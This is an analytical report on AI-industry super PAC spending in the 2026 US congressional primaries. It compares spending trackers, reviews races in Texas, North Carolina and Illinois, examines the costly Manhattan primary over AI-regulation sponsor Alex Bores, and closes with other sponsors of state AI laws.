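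Some totals include recipients that have little to do with AI policy. Citation Needed counts more than $207 million in gifts from the AI industry to 851 federal recipients. That includes $42 million for Trump, who was not on the ballot, and $23.8 million for the crypto network Fairshake. Without those two recipients, the total is about $141 million. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts more than $321 million for the AI and crypto industries' super PACs combined.

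Trackers' totals also differ because some include state races and others don't. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a spring 2026 post, introduced AI Vote Guide, a website that covers seven networks and includes Meta's state committees. Its total was roughly $185 million. Around the same time, Transformer's tracker showed $11.7 million because it included only money that AI-focused super PACs had already spent on federal races.

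| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker, to 6 November | Spending on federal candidates by both sides |
| More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center, September | Gifts by AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides |
| About $185 million | AI Vote Guide, spring | Money put into seven networks, including Meta's state committees |
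| More than $207 million | Citation Needed | AI industry gifts to federal candidates, parties and super PACs |
| More than $321 million | Brennan Center | Money put into AI and crypto super PACs |

Spending totals also depend on the date. Public First's super PACs had spent $3.48 million when AI Vote Guide launched. By late June they had spent $16.6 million, according to OpenSecrets data in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

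The trackers also sort the groups differently. Transformer separates "pro-innovation" from "pro-safety" spending, and company gifts from those of employees. Citation Needed groups both camps as AI-aligned and describes Jobs and Democracy PAC as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates", although the committee backs people who want stricter rules. Its list of races, *Elections*, also records whether each committee achieved its goal, usually meaning that its candidate won or its target lost. A super PAC therefore gets the same credit for supporting a safe incumbent as for helping a losing candidate win.

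## The spring primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

Texas and North Carolina voted on 3 March 2026 and Illinois on 17 March. Texas races without a majority winner went to runoffs on 26 May. The two AI networks supported eleven House candidates in these three states, and ten won their primaries. Nearly all the winners had another large advantage, such as Donald Trump's endorsement or a seat already in Congress.

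The amounts in the table come mainly from The Texas Tribune and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker critical of the spending.

| Race | Candidate | Who paid, and how much | Result | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th (R) | Chris Gober | American Mission, $748,000 | Won, 51% to 14% | Trump's endorsement |
| Texas 8th (R) | Jessica Steinmann | American Mission, $511,000 | Won without a runoff | Trump's endorsement |
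| Texas 32nd (R) | Jace Yarbrough | American Mission, $130,000 | Led with 49%; runner-up withdrew | Trump's endorsement |
| Texas 19th (R) | Tom Sell | American Mission, $579,000 | Won runoff, 66% to 34% | Large lead in March |
| Texas 9th (R) | Alex Mealer | Defending Our Values, $610,000, plus $98,000 against her opponent | Won runoff, 69% to 31% | Trump's endorsement, lead in March |
| Texas 35th (R) | Carlos De La Cruz | Defending Our Values, $1.49 million | Won runoff, 58% to 42% | Trump's endorsement |
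| Texas 33rd (D) | Colin Allred | Jobs and Democracy, $400,000 | Won runoff, 55% to 45% | Former congressman |
| North Carolina 4th (D) | Valerie Foushee | Jobs and Democracy, $1.6 million | Won, 49.2% to 48.2% | Incumbent |
| North Carolina 1st (R) | Laurie Buckhout | American Mission, $500,000 | Beat four opponents | Nominee in 2024 |
| Illinois 2nd (D) | Jesse Jackson Jr. | Think Big, $1.43 million | Lost, 29% to 40% | Former congressman |
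| Illinois 8th (D) | Melissa Bean | Think Big, $1.1 million | Won, 32% to 27% | Former congresswoman |

### Texas

Retirements and a new Republican-drawn map had left Texas with many open seats. Trump endorsed nine House candidates who were not incumbents, according to FOX 26 Houston's *How did Trump-endorsed candidates fare in the Texas primaries?* (2026). All nine became nominees. Five had help from an AI network, and the other four do not appear in the tracker's log. The AI money may have made some of these victories larger or cheaper, but Republicans with Trump's support hardly needed it in Texas.

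Gober's race comes closest to an exception. He had endorsements from Trump and from the retiring incumbent, Michael McCaul, but he faced nine opponents and needed more than half the vote to avoid a runoff. He won 38,410 of 74,947 votes, fewer than 1,000 more than half, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas' 10th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Republican primary)*. American Mission accounted for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, so it may well have spared him a runoff. He would have entered that runoff 37 points ahead of Ben Bius, a property developer who accused "tech billionaires" of trying to buy the seat.

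Sell, a Lubbock businessman, was Leading the Future's boldest choice in the state. Trump did not endorse him before the March vote, and the state's two most powerful Republicans, Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, supported his runoff opponent, Abraham Enriquez. American Mission waited until Sell had won 40% in the first round, more than double anyone else's share, and then spent its $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff.

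Public First's three Texas candidates all needed runoffs. Mealer, an Army veteran, had led in March and had the support of Republican House leaders. Her opponent, state representative Briscoe Cain, had Abbott's endorsement, but outside groups spent millions of dollars supporting her and left him far behind, as The Texas Tribune reported. Defending Our Values was therefore one of several groups backing a candidate who was already ahead.

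De La Cruz finished nearly 3,000 votes behind John Lujan in March, despite Trump's endorsement and almost $480,000 in spending by Defending Our Values. The super PAC then spent about $1 million more, and he won the runoff by 16 points. This is the best evidence in Texas that AI money helped a trailing candidate win, though the other candidates Trump endorsed also won their runoffs.

The Democratic runoff in the 33rd District set Allred against Representative Julie Johnson, who had succeeded him in Congress. Both wanted federal rules for AI. Allred proposed a framework that would leave state laws in force, which was close to Public First's position. His website had a chatbot, presented as his puppy, that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Johnson complained that the chatbot was spreading misinformation about his record and endorsements.

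Leading the Future accounted for more than three-quarters of AI super PAC spending on Texas congressional races through mid-March. By the end of the runoffs, Public First had spent more, with about $2.6 million to Leading the Future's $2 million.

### North Carolina

Foushee's primary in the 4th District, around Durham, was much closer than any of the races in Texas. Her challenger was Nida Allam, a county commissioner endorsed by Senator Bernie Sanders. Foushee won by just over 1,000 votes. Allam could have asked for a recount but conceded the next day, according to Carolina Journal.

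Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million for Foushee, nearly three times the roughly $550,000 she had reported raising herself. Most of the PAC's money arrived in the last days of the campaign. NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* reported that the spending made this the most expensive primary in the state's history. The PAC's spending decided the race if it moved even 1% of voters from Allam to Foushee.

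Allam also had nearly $2 million in outside support from Justice Democrats, the Working Families Party and two other groups, according to Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee*. One of them, American Priorities, spent at least $500,000 and wanted less military aid for Israel, according to WFDD (2026). Some of its money came from technology executives in other states. The AI money thus brought Foushee roughly level with Allam in outside support, and voters had issues besides AI policy to consider.

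Allam made the money an issue in the final days of the campaign. Her advertisement accused Foushee of taking help from the AI company that had "powered Trump's attacks on Iran", a reference to the military's reported use of Claude. After losing, Allam said that "the AI lobby just bought their first seat in Congress" (WUNC, 2026). The press also treated the money as Anthropic's, since the limits on the company's gift were not yet public. Foushee replied that voters had rejected "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups". She listed regulating AI and overturning *Citizens United* among her priorities, although overturning that ruling would threaten the kind of spending that had just helped her.

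Buckhout's race in the 1st District drew less notice. A retired Army colonel, she narrowly lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, in 2024. Republicans then redrew the district in their favor. She beat a state senator, a sheriff and two others for the chance to face Davis again, according to the law firm Williams Mullen (2026).

### Illinois

The technology industry got its worst headlines of the spring in Illinois. Brown (2026) wrote in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often". This is true of the two industries together, but crypto spent most of the money and had the worst losses.

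Fairshake and its affiliate Protect Progress spent $10 million opposing Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who still won the Senate nomination. Fairshake spent another $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who also won, in the 7th District. Ford had supported state legislation to regulate both AI and crypto, but the attacks on him came from the crypto industry. Leading the Future spent about $2.5 million on two House races and won one. Meta spent separately on state House races.

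Leading the Future's loss was in the 2nd District, on Chicago's South Side and beyond. Jackson had represented the district for 17 years before resigning in 2012 and going to prison for misusing campaign funds, a conviction he had to explain in this race. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, beat him by 11 points, according to WTTW News' *Donna Miller Declared Winner in Crowded 2nd Congressional District Democratic Primary* (2026). Affordable Chicago Now, a group linked to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), spent nearly $4.4 million supporting her, three times what Think Big spent on Jackson.

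Brown appears to be wrong in describing the race as a clash between the two AI networks, with Jobs and Democracy PAC spending about $1 million against Jackson. The PAC had reported such spending but amended every item to zero on 7 March, ten days before the vote, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists no AI money against him.

Bean's victory in the 8th District, in Chicago's suburbs, is hard to credit to AI money. She had held the seat for three terms before losing it in 2010, and super PACs spent more than $7 million supporting her comeback, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Melissa Bean wins 8th Congressional District primary* (2026). Think Big supplied $1.1 million, about a sixth of the total. Elect Chicago Women, another group with reported ties to AIPAC, spent about $4 million, and Protect Progress spent $557,000. Think Big's money was still useful in an eight-way race that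 Bean won by five points.

### What the advertisements said

The ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". It promised investment in American technology to "defeat China" but did not mention AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Steinmann's ad said she would support "American innovation", the police and a lower cost of living. In Illinois, the technology groups' ads promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies. In Oregon, Think Big praised Representative Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma".

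Public First mostly did the same. One of its advertisements quoted Trump as saying that Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, "will never let you down". Wieder (2026) found in *'I got crushed'* that both networks largely avoided mentioning AI and mostly kept out of each other's races. The big exception to both patterns was the June primary in Manhattan, where they fought over Alex Bores and his AI law.

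Leading the Future's reason is fairly obvious. Most voters are wary of AI and do not want data centers nearby. In a Gallup poll that Gold cites, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI's development. An advertisement praising a candidate for wanting lighter rules could easily lose the candidate votes.

Public First cannot have had the same worry, since its position is the popular one. Its choice probably reflected a judgment about what decides votes. Republican campaigns that spring were running ads about loyalty to Trump and, very often, immigration, according to Axios' *Trump dominates Republican midterm ads for House, Senate* (2026). The same reasoning explained Fairshake's ads in Ohio. Such advertising can still buy influence. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf,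 and that the industry's spending may make policymakers afraid to anger it.

White objects that the strategy depends on voters' ignorance. People who vote for a "MAGA warrior" or an enemy of the drug companies may also elect someone whose position on AI they were never asked about. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which supports candidates opposed to corporate power, made a similar complaint in Illinois, saying that corporate money was being used to present the industry's candidates as "fearless progressives".

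David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, was less concerned. He told Kofsky (2026), in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*, that the groups were spending openly to persuade voters and that this "might actually be democracy functioning really well". He is right that the spending was public and that voters made the choice, but the advertisements were mostly about issues other than AI.

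White also thinks voters often reject the money once they learn of it, and cites Stratton and Ford. Both faced opposition funded by crypto money, and Stratton had a $12 million super PAC supporting her. Bius and Allam told voters about AI money and lost, although Allam came very close.

### How candidates signaled their interest

Candidates could use their public websites to tell the networks where they stood without breaking the coordination rules. The New York Times' *How some candidates for the midterms are using social media posts* described candidates using posts and "niche buzzwords" to attract AI and crypto super PACs. The two industries began the year with nearly $250 million to spend.

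China was the most common theme. Kofsky found similar statements on the websites of Buckhout, Steinmann and Gober that China must not overtake the United States in AI. Yarbrough also listed beating China on AI among his priorities. Steinmann devoted whole sections to AI and crypto, and promised to cut regulation and "keep crypto entrepreneurs here at home". A donor could learn a good deal from these promises, and they would have offended very few Republican voters.

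The positions on De La Cruz's website were closer to Public First's. He was running for the House in San Antonio and wanted tighter export controls on AI chips and better security at AI laboratories, which are unusually specialized concerns for a House candidate. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United said that AI super PACs do not enter a race "by accident" and are "following signals". This does not prove that anyone changed a position to attract money. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the groups are looking for "kindred spirits" who already agree with them.

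Mealer had Public First's support, but she told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations" nationwide and would help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urged Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, a central aim of Leading the Future. Public First may have backed her more to gain goodwill with a likely member of Congress than to secure a vote for its program.

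### How the networks expanded

After the first night of primaries, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said its three successful candidates would be "champions for innovation in Congress". In April Zac Moffatt told Fox News that recent success had "allowed us to expand our footprint". The network pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans running in safe districts: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Trump had endorsed Flint and McGowan by then, but not Kingston. The next day the network announced support for five House Democrats.

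Public First had less success at first. Foushee was its only winner on 3 March, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called Public First's results mixed. Its three super PACs together held under $3 million at the end of March, a small fraction of Leading the Future's cash.

All five candidates that either network supported in the 19 May primaries won. American Mission had spent $676,000 on Andy Barr, who had Trump's endorsement and won Kentucky's Republican Senate primary by 36 points. It had also supported two Georgia Republicans, Kingston and Houston Gaines, who both won without a runoff. Think Big supported Hoyle, an incumbent who took 78% of the vote. Public First supported Bob Brooks, a Pennsylvania firefighter who was already leading the polls when Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $263,000 on him. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026)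 noted that Leading the Future had so far done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones.

The networks sometimes supported the same candidate. Defending Our Values spent $808,000 on Kevin Hern, a strong favorite for the Republican Senate nomination in Oklahoma, and American Mission added $221,000 in June. Public First also began to spend through other groups. Its nonprofit gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, a Democrat running for the House in San Francisco.

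In Montana, American Mission spent $877,000 on Flint, who won his June primary by 30 points. "I got crushed," his opponent, Al Olszewski, told Wieder, adding that a grassroots candidate could not compete with that kind of money. In May, Leading the Future also endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and promoted them through its nonprofit, Build American AI.

Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). CNBC counted at least $44 million in spending by the two networks on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June. The networks spent far more on Bores's primary in Manhattan than on any of the spring races.

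## New York's 12th District: the fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and has the highest income per person of any congressional district, according to Michigan Public. Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one, so the winner of the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to go to Congress. Many candidates ran to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after serving in the House since 1992. The race became one of the most expensive House primaries in American history, mostly because the two AI networks fought over Alex Bores.

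### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer, was 35 at the time of the primary and had represented part of the East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He sponsored the RAISE Act there, and after entering the race in October 2025 he promised to pursue AI regulation in Congress. His platform, which Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) previewed in February, also covered children's online safety, data privacy, deepfakes, data centers and AI's effect on jobs.

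Leading the Future named Alex Bores its first target on 17 November 2025. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the United States in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores learned of this by phone the day before, he wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). Governor Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the network may also have hoped to influence her.

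The network said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Micah Lasher, another assemblymember in the race, had co-sponsored the same bill, so the same objection applied to him, but no AI group is known to have spent money against him.

Bores made a better example because he was the bill's lead sponsor, the seat was open, and he would probably lose anyway in such a large field. White wrote in *A tremendous birthday present* that Leading the Future had copied the tactic from the crypto committees, and that it was risky because it would backfire badly if the attention helped Bores win. White told Michigan Public that defeating him would mainly serve as a warning, because one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

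### The other candidates

Eight Democrats were on the ballot. Lasher, 44, had represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly only since 2025, but he had worked for Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) described him as a longtime member of the Democratic establishment who ran as the most experienced candidate.

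Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had a large following on social media. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, promised to serve a single term and devote it to impeaching Donald Trump. Nina Schwalbe, a scientist, became better known only near the end of the campaign.

The main candidates agreed on most issues. In an interview with *The New Yorker*, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. They were also close on AI. Axios reported that Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. A voter who wanted stricter AI rules could reasonably choose either of them.

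### The advertisements

Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, ran its first ad against Bores in December 2025, spending nearly $120,000 on it, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). An early ad, probably this one, said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The network's ads elsewhere avoided AI, and this argument was a weak one to make to Manhattan Democrats.

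In January, Think Big switched to immigration and spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad about Bores's former job at the data company Palantir, which has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The ad said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". The charge was especially damaging in that district because most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish the agency, and federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis.

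Bores's campaign sent letters to Think Big and the television stations demanding that they stop running the ad. Bores said that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he worked on. He is named on a 2018 patent for a database system, which his campaign said helped the Justice Department read banks' loan records and had nothing to do with ICE. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future replied that Bores should disclose all his work for Palantir and what the company had paid him.

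Bores's time at Palantir did overlap with the ICE contract. In a statement carried by KEYT, he said he quit because of the contract, giving up "millions of dollars". But the controversy over it began well before he left, and City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) noted that he "didn't leave quickly". The reporting supports the claim that he stayed at a company working for ICE, but not Think Big's stronger claim that he built the agency's technology.

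The attack also left Leading the Future open to a charge of hypocrisy, because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, not to Think Big. City & State called this a technical distinction, which seems right, since both belong to the same network.

Think Big had spent $1,217,293.68 against Bores in 2026 by 13 February, according to a report it filed with the FEC (2026). Public First began spending on the race soon after Anthropic announced its first gift to the network's nonprofit on 12 February. The network's first purchase was worth $450,000, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*.

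Each network blamed the other for starting the fight. Vlasto said his side had known "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and the groups they fund would spend millions on Bores. Public First calls itself a "counterforce", a word Leading the Future's founders had used for their own group. Think Big had been advertising against Bores for about two months before Public First's first reported spending on him.

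Bores's own campaign ran an ad with the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who, according to his family, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The ad, which The Next Web described four days before the primary, presented the family's loss as a reason to regulate AI. The president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had helped fund the campaign against Bores.

Most of the money for Bores came late. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists about $4.2 million in purchases between 12 and 18 June by Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's super PAC for Democratic races. The purchases include television time, online and newspaper ads, billboards and a truck carrying a billboard. Some entries for the same day have identical amounts, so the list may contain duplicates.

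Think Big reported only one expense against Bores in those seven days, a $70,738 mailing. It may have bought its television time earlier or decided that further attacks were not worth the cost.

| Date | Total spent against Bores | Total spent for Bores by AI-focused groups |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | About $120,000 | None known |
| 13 February 2026 | About $1.3 million | None known |
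| 17 June | $7.6 million | About $12 million |
| After the primary | About $8.15 million | About $19.3 million |

### Reconciling the totals

The amount spent against Bores is fairly settled. White counted $8.15 million shortly before the vote, and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) put it at roughly $8 million. The $10 million in the title of Bores's essay is higher than both.

Spending for Bores is harder to determine because several groups supported him. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Subtracting the $8.15 million spent against him leaves about $13.2 million, which matches Citation Needed's total for Public First. Three other committees made up the rest of the spending for him.

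| Committee | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC (staff of AI companies and Jane Street) | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | $285,000 |
| Total | About $19.3 million |

The Guardrails Alliance figure is the sum of two estimated purchases on 18 June, the day the group launched. News outlets put its spending on Bores at $250,000.

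The $13 million total includes only Public First, while the $19 million total includes all four committees. *City & State* cites *Politico*'s figure of about $18 million, which probably leaves out some late purchases or one of the smaller groups.

A few days before the primary, White put all AI-focused spending on the race, for and against Bores, at $19 million, but three days after the primary, Rogelberg gave the same figure for spending in support of Bores alone.

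Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) report in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* that outside spending totaled more than $39 million, including $10 million that Bloomberg put into a super PAC for Lasher. The AI groups spent $27.5 million, which leaves about $1.5 million from everyone else. The Information rounded the AI groups' spending up to nearly $30 million.

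On the day of the primary, Leading the Future complained that five "dark-money super PACs" were trying to "prop up" Bores, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The "dark-money" label partly fits Jobs and Democracy PAC, which received nearly $10 million that quarter from a nonprofit that does not name its donors. It fits less well for You Can Push Back, whose money came from a billionaire who openly supported Bores.

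### The result

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, or four percentage points.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

If 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, Bores would have won. That is 2% of everyone who voted.

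In his victory speech, Lasher said he had "some news for the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he said, referring to how to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment". He presumably meant OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company is known to have put its own money into the race. Bores congratulated Lasher and told supporters they had made "a mark that won't soon be forgotten".

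### Dollars per vote

Dividing the outside money by the votes gives an average cost:

- All AI-focused support for Bores: $19.3 million ÷ 37,637 votes = about $513 per vote.
- Public First's support alone: $13.2 million ÷ 37,637 = about $351 per vote.
- Think Big's attacks: $8.15 million ÷ 37,637 = about $217 for each vote Bores received anyway.
- Bloomberg's support for Lasher: $10 million ÷ 41,940 = about $238 per vote.

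These averages understate the cost of each additional vote, because many people would have voted for Bores without seeing an advertisement. If the support raised his share by five percentage points, or about 5,400 votes, each of those votes would have cost nearly $3,600.

By 3 June, Bores's own campaign had raised $3.7 million, less than a fifth of what the four committees spent on him. Lasher had raised $2.6 million. Conway, who finished fifth, had raised the most, $6.6 million.

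### Why Lasher may have won

Groups supporting Bores spent $19.3 million, slightly more than the total of about $18 million spent by Think Big and Bloomberg. Think Big spent $8.15 million against Bores, and Bloomberg's $10 million also worked against him. Some voters whom Think Big's attacks turned away from Bores may have gone to Schlossberg or Conway, so Lasher did not necessarily get the full benefit.

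Lasher also had valuable endorsements. Nadler backed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Hochul and two candidates who had dropped out, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind, also endorsed him. But Bores had establishment support too, from Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the district until 2023, and from large unions, including the United Federation of Teachers.

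Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not endorse anyone in the race. The candidates he endorsed won the city's three other competitive House primaries, so his support might have changed such a close result.

Lasher was also strong among older voters. He led Bores by 32% to 21% among likely voters aged 50 and over in a Siena Research Institute poll for AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, about three weeks before the primary. On election day he easily won the Upper West Side and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, Bores's base. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

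The polls before the vote are less helpful because no public poll shows where Bores stood before Leading the Future named him, and those from early 2026 differ. A February poll that Schoen Cooperman conducted for Leading the Future put Bores at 11%, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*. A few days later, Public Policy Polling's *Survey of 608 likely Democratic primary voters* (2026) put him at 20%. The table also includes Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) and Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling*.

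| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Hart Research Associates, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Emerson College Polling, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| Result, 23 June | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% |

The polls also differ on whether Bores gained ground in the spring, while both networks were spending. Public Policy Polling, Hart and Emerson all had him at about 20% between late February and mid-May. GQR had him rising from 11% to 26% over the same period, but had Lasher rising almost as much, from 11% to 23%. About a third of voters were still undecided in Emerson's May poll. Bores and Lasher gained roughly equal amounts between that poll and election day, although Bores had far more advertising in the final days.

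The money that helped Bores may also have hurt him. He had been campaigning against tech billionaires, but by June one of them, Larsen, was among his largest supporters. Lasher and Schlossberg attacked Bores over Larsen's support, saying he would be a puppet of the crypto industry.

### Did the attack backfire?

On the day Leading the Future named Bores as a target, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) predicted that the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Bores thanked the super PAC for drawing attention to the issue. After the vote, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and that the backlash had carried him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

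There is some evidence for this. In late February, 27% of likely voters told Public Policy Polling they had recently heard a lot about Bores, and another 28% had heard some, which is good for a state legislator running against a Kennedy. In the Hart poll, he led Lasher by 38% to 24% among voters who knew all four main candidates. But voters who know all four candidates three months before a primary follow politics closely and may have preferred Bores for other reasons.

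Calvin's account of the polls is weaker than it sounds. The only public poll with Bores in single digits, a Schoen Cooperman survey from early February, had him at 9% about two months after Think Big's ads started. Lasher was at 8% in the same survey and finished ahead of Bores, without a super PAC attacking him over AI. Much of Bores's rise could have come from voters making up their minds. The attacks probably helped him attract donors and press coverage, and they let Public First present him as someone who needed defending. But the publicity came with $8 million of hostile advertising, much of it presumably about ICE.

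### What each network gained

Leading the Future did not celebrate when its first target lost. Asked about the result, Vlasto told Axios only that the group would continue supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this to mean that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. He is not neutral, since Encode helped write California's frontier AI law, but a group that wanted to frighten legislators had good reason to boast if it thought anyone would believe it.

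The result was a mixed warning to legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill. Bores lost after months of attacks on his character, but his allies outspent the attackers by more than two to one, and the winner had co-sponsored his bill. Unlike Fairshake in Ohio, Leading the Future did not see the candidate it opposed lose to an industry ally.

If Leading the Future aimed to keep supporters of AI regulation out of the seat, it failed. Rogelberg notes that Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda on AI as Bores, whom he beat. But Leading the Future had never opposed Lasher, and by June it had endorsed the final RAISE Act, so it cannot have objected to everyone who supported the law. It did keep out Bores, the legislator who knew the subject best and had made it central to his campaign. A member who writes bills and recruits colleagues can have more influence than one who only votes for them,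 and that difference may have mattered to the network's donors.

Public First failed more clearly. It put more than half of the money for its first 14 races into supporting Bores, and he lost, though he would have won if 2% of the voters had switched to him. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the network wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". That would have been a powerful reply to Leading the Future.

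Public First kept its promise that no politician who supported AI safeguards would stand alone. Its supporters could also take comfort from Lasher's record, but they can't credit their money for his victory, since they had spent it supporting Bores. Lasher's remarks on election night suggest he felt he owed neither side anything.

Kovacevich doubted that the networks would fight another race like this one. Sledge suggested that the race had led the AI industry to keep a lower profile, since its super PACs spent much less on congressional races after the primaries. The race may explain the drop in spending, but public anger over data centers and jobs was also growing at the time.

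## Other sponsors of state AI laws, and whether threats of spending deter them

At least five sponsors of state AI bills ran for higher office in 2026, including Bores and Micah Lasher, who beat him. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won seats in Congress, and Doug Fiefia of Utah beat a senator of his own party for a state Senate nomination. No AI super PAC is known to have attacked Lasher, Wiener, Rutinel or Fiefia. If Leading the Future's campaign against Bores frightened other legislators, it did so mainly by showing them what could happen to them.

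### Scott Wiener

Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which became law. On 22 October 2025, two days after Bores entered his own race, Wiener announced his run for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, an appeal to donors published the same day, called Wiener and Bores the country's biggest legislative champions for AI safety. It also warned that political donations are public and could affect donors' careers. People who listed OpenAI as their employer later gave about $220,000 directly to Wiener, Bores and Rutinel, according to a Transformer analysis that Fearn cites.

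Wiener's largest outside supporters had mixed motives. Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Garry Tan funded Abundant Future, a super PAC supporting him. The Intercept (2026) noted that Wiener opposed a one-time state tax on billionaires and a San Francisco tax on the city's wealthiest businesses, positions that matched the two donors' priorities. Public First's interest was more clearly in his AI laws. According to Zhou's *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (2026), it added $3 million in October to the $500,000 it had already put toward supporting him.

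Scott Wiener's opponent in November was Connie Chan, a city supervisor who refused corporate PAC money. Her campaign said he had "cozied up to Big AI and corporate money" (Gazetteer SF, *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic*). Chan raised more than Wiener between July and September, but he was still $3 million ahead overall (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*). She conceded the day after the election, when he led by 55.5% to 44.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

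Leading the Future did not target Wiener, even though he had done more than Bores to bring about state AI laws. One likely reason is that Wiener was hard to beat, which may also be why Fairshake avoided Elizabeth Warren in 2024. Leading the Future also had no obvious ally to support, since Chan was openly skeptical of AI and wanted Congress to limit the jobs it destroys.

### Manny Rutinel

Rutinel, a Democratic state representative, was a House sponsor of Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law about discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. He ran for Congress in the 8th District, north of Denver, one of the most competitive districts in the country.

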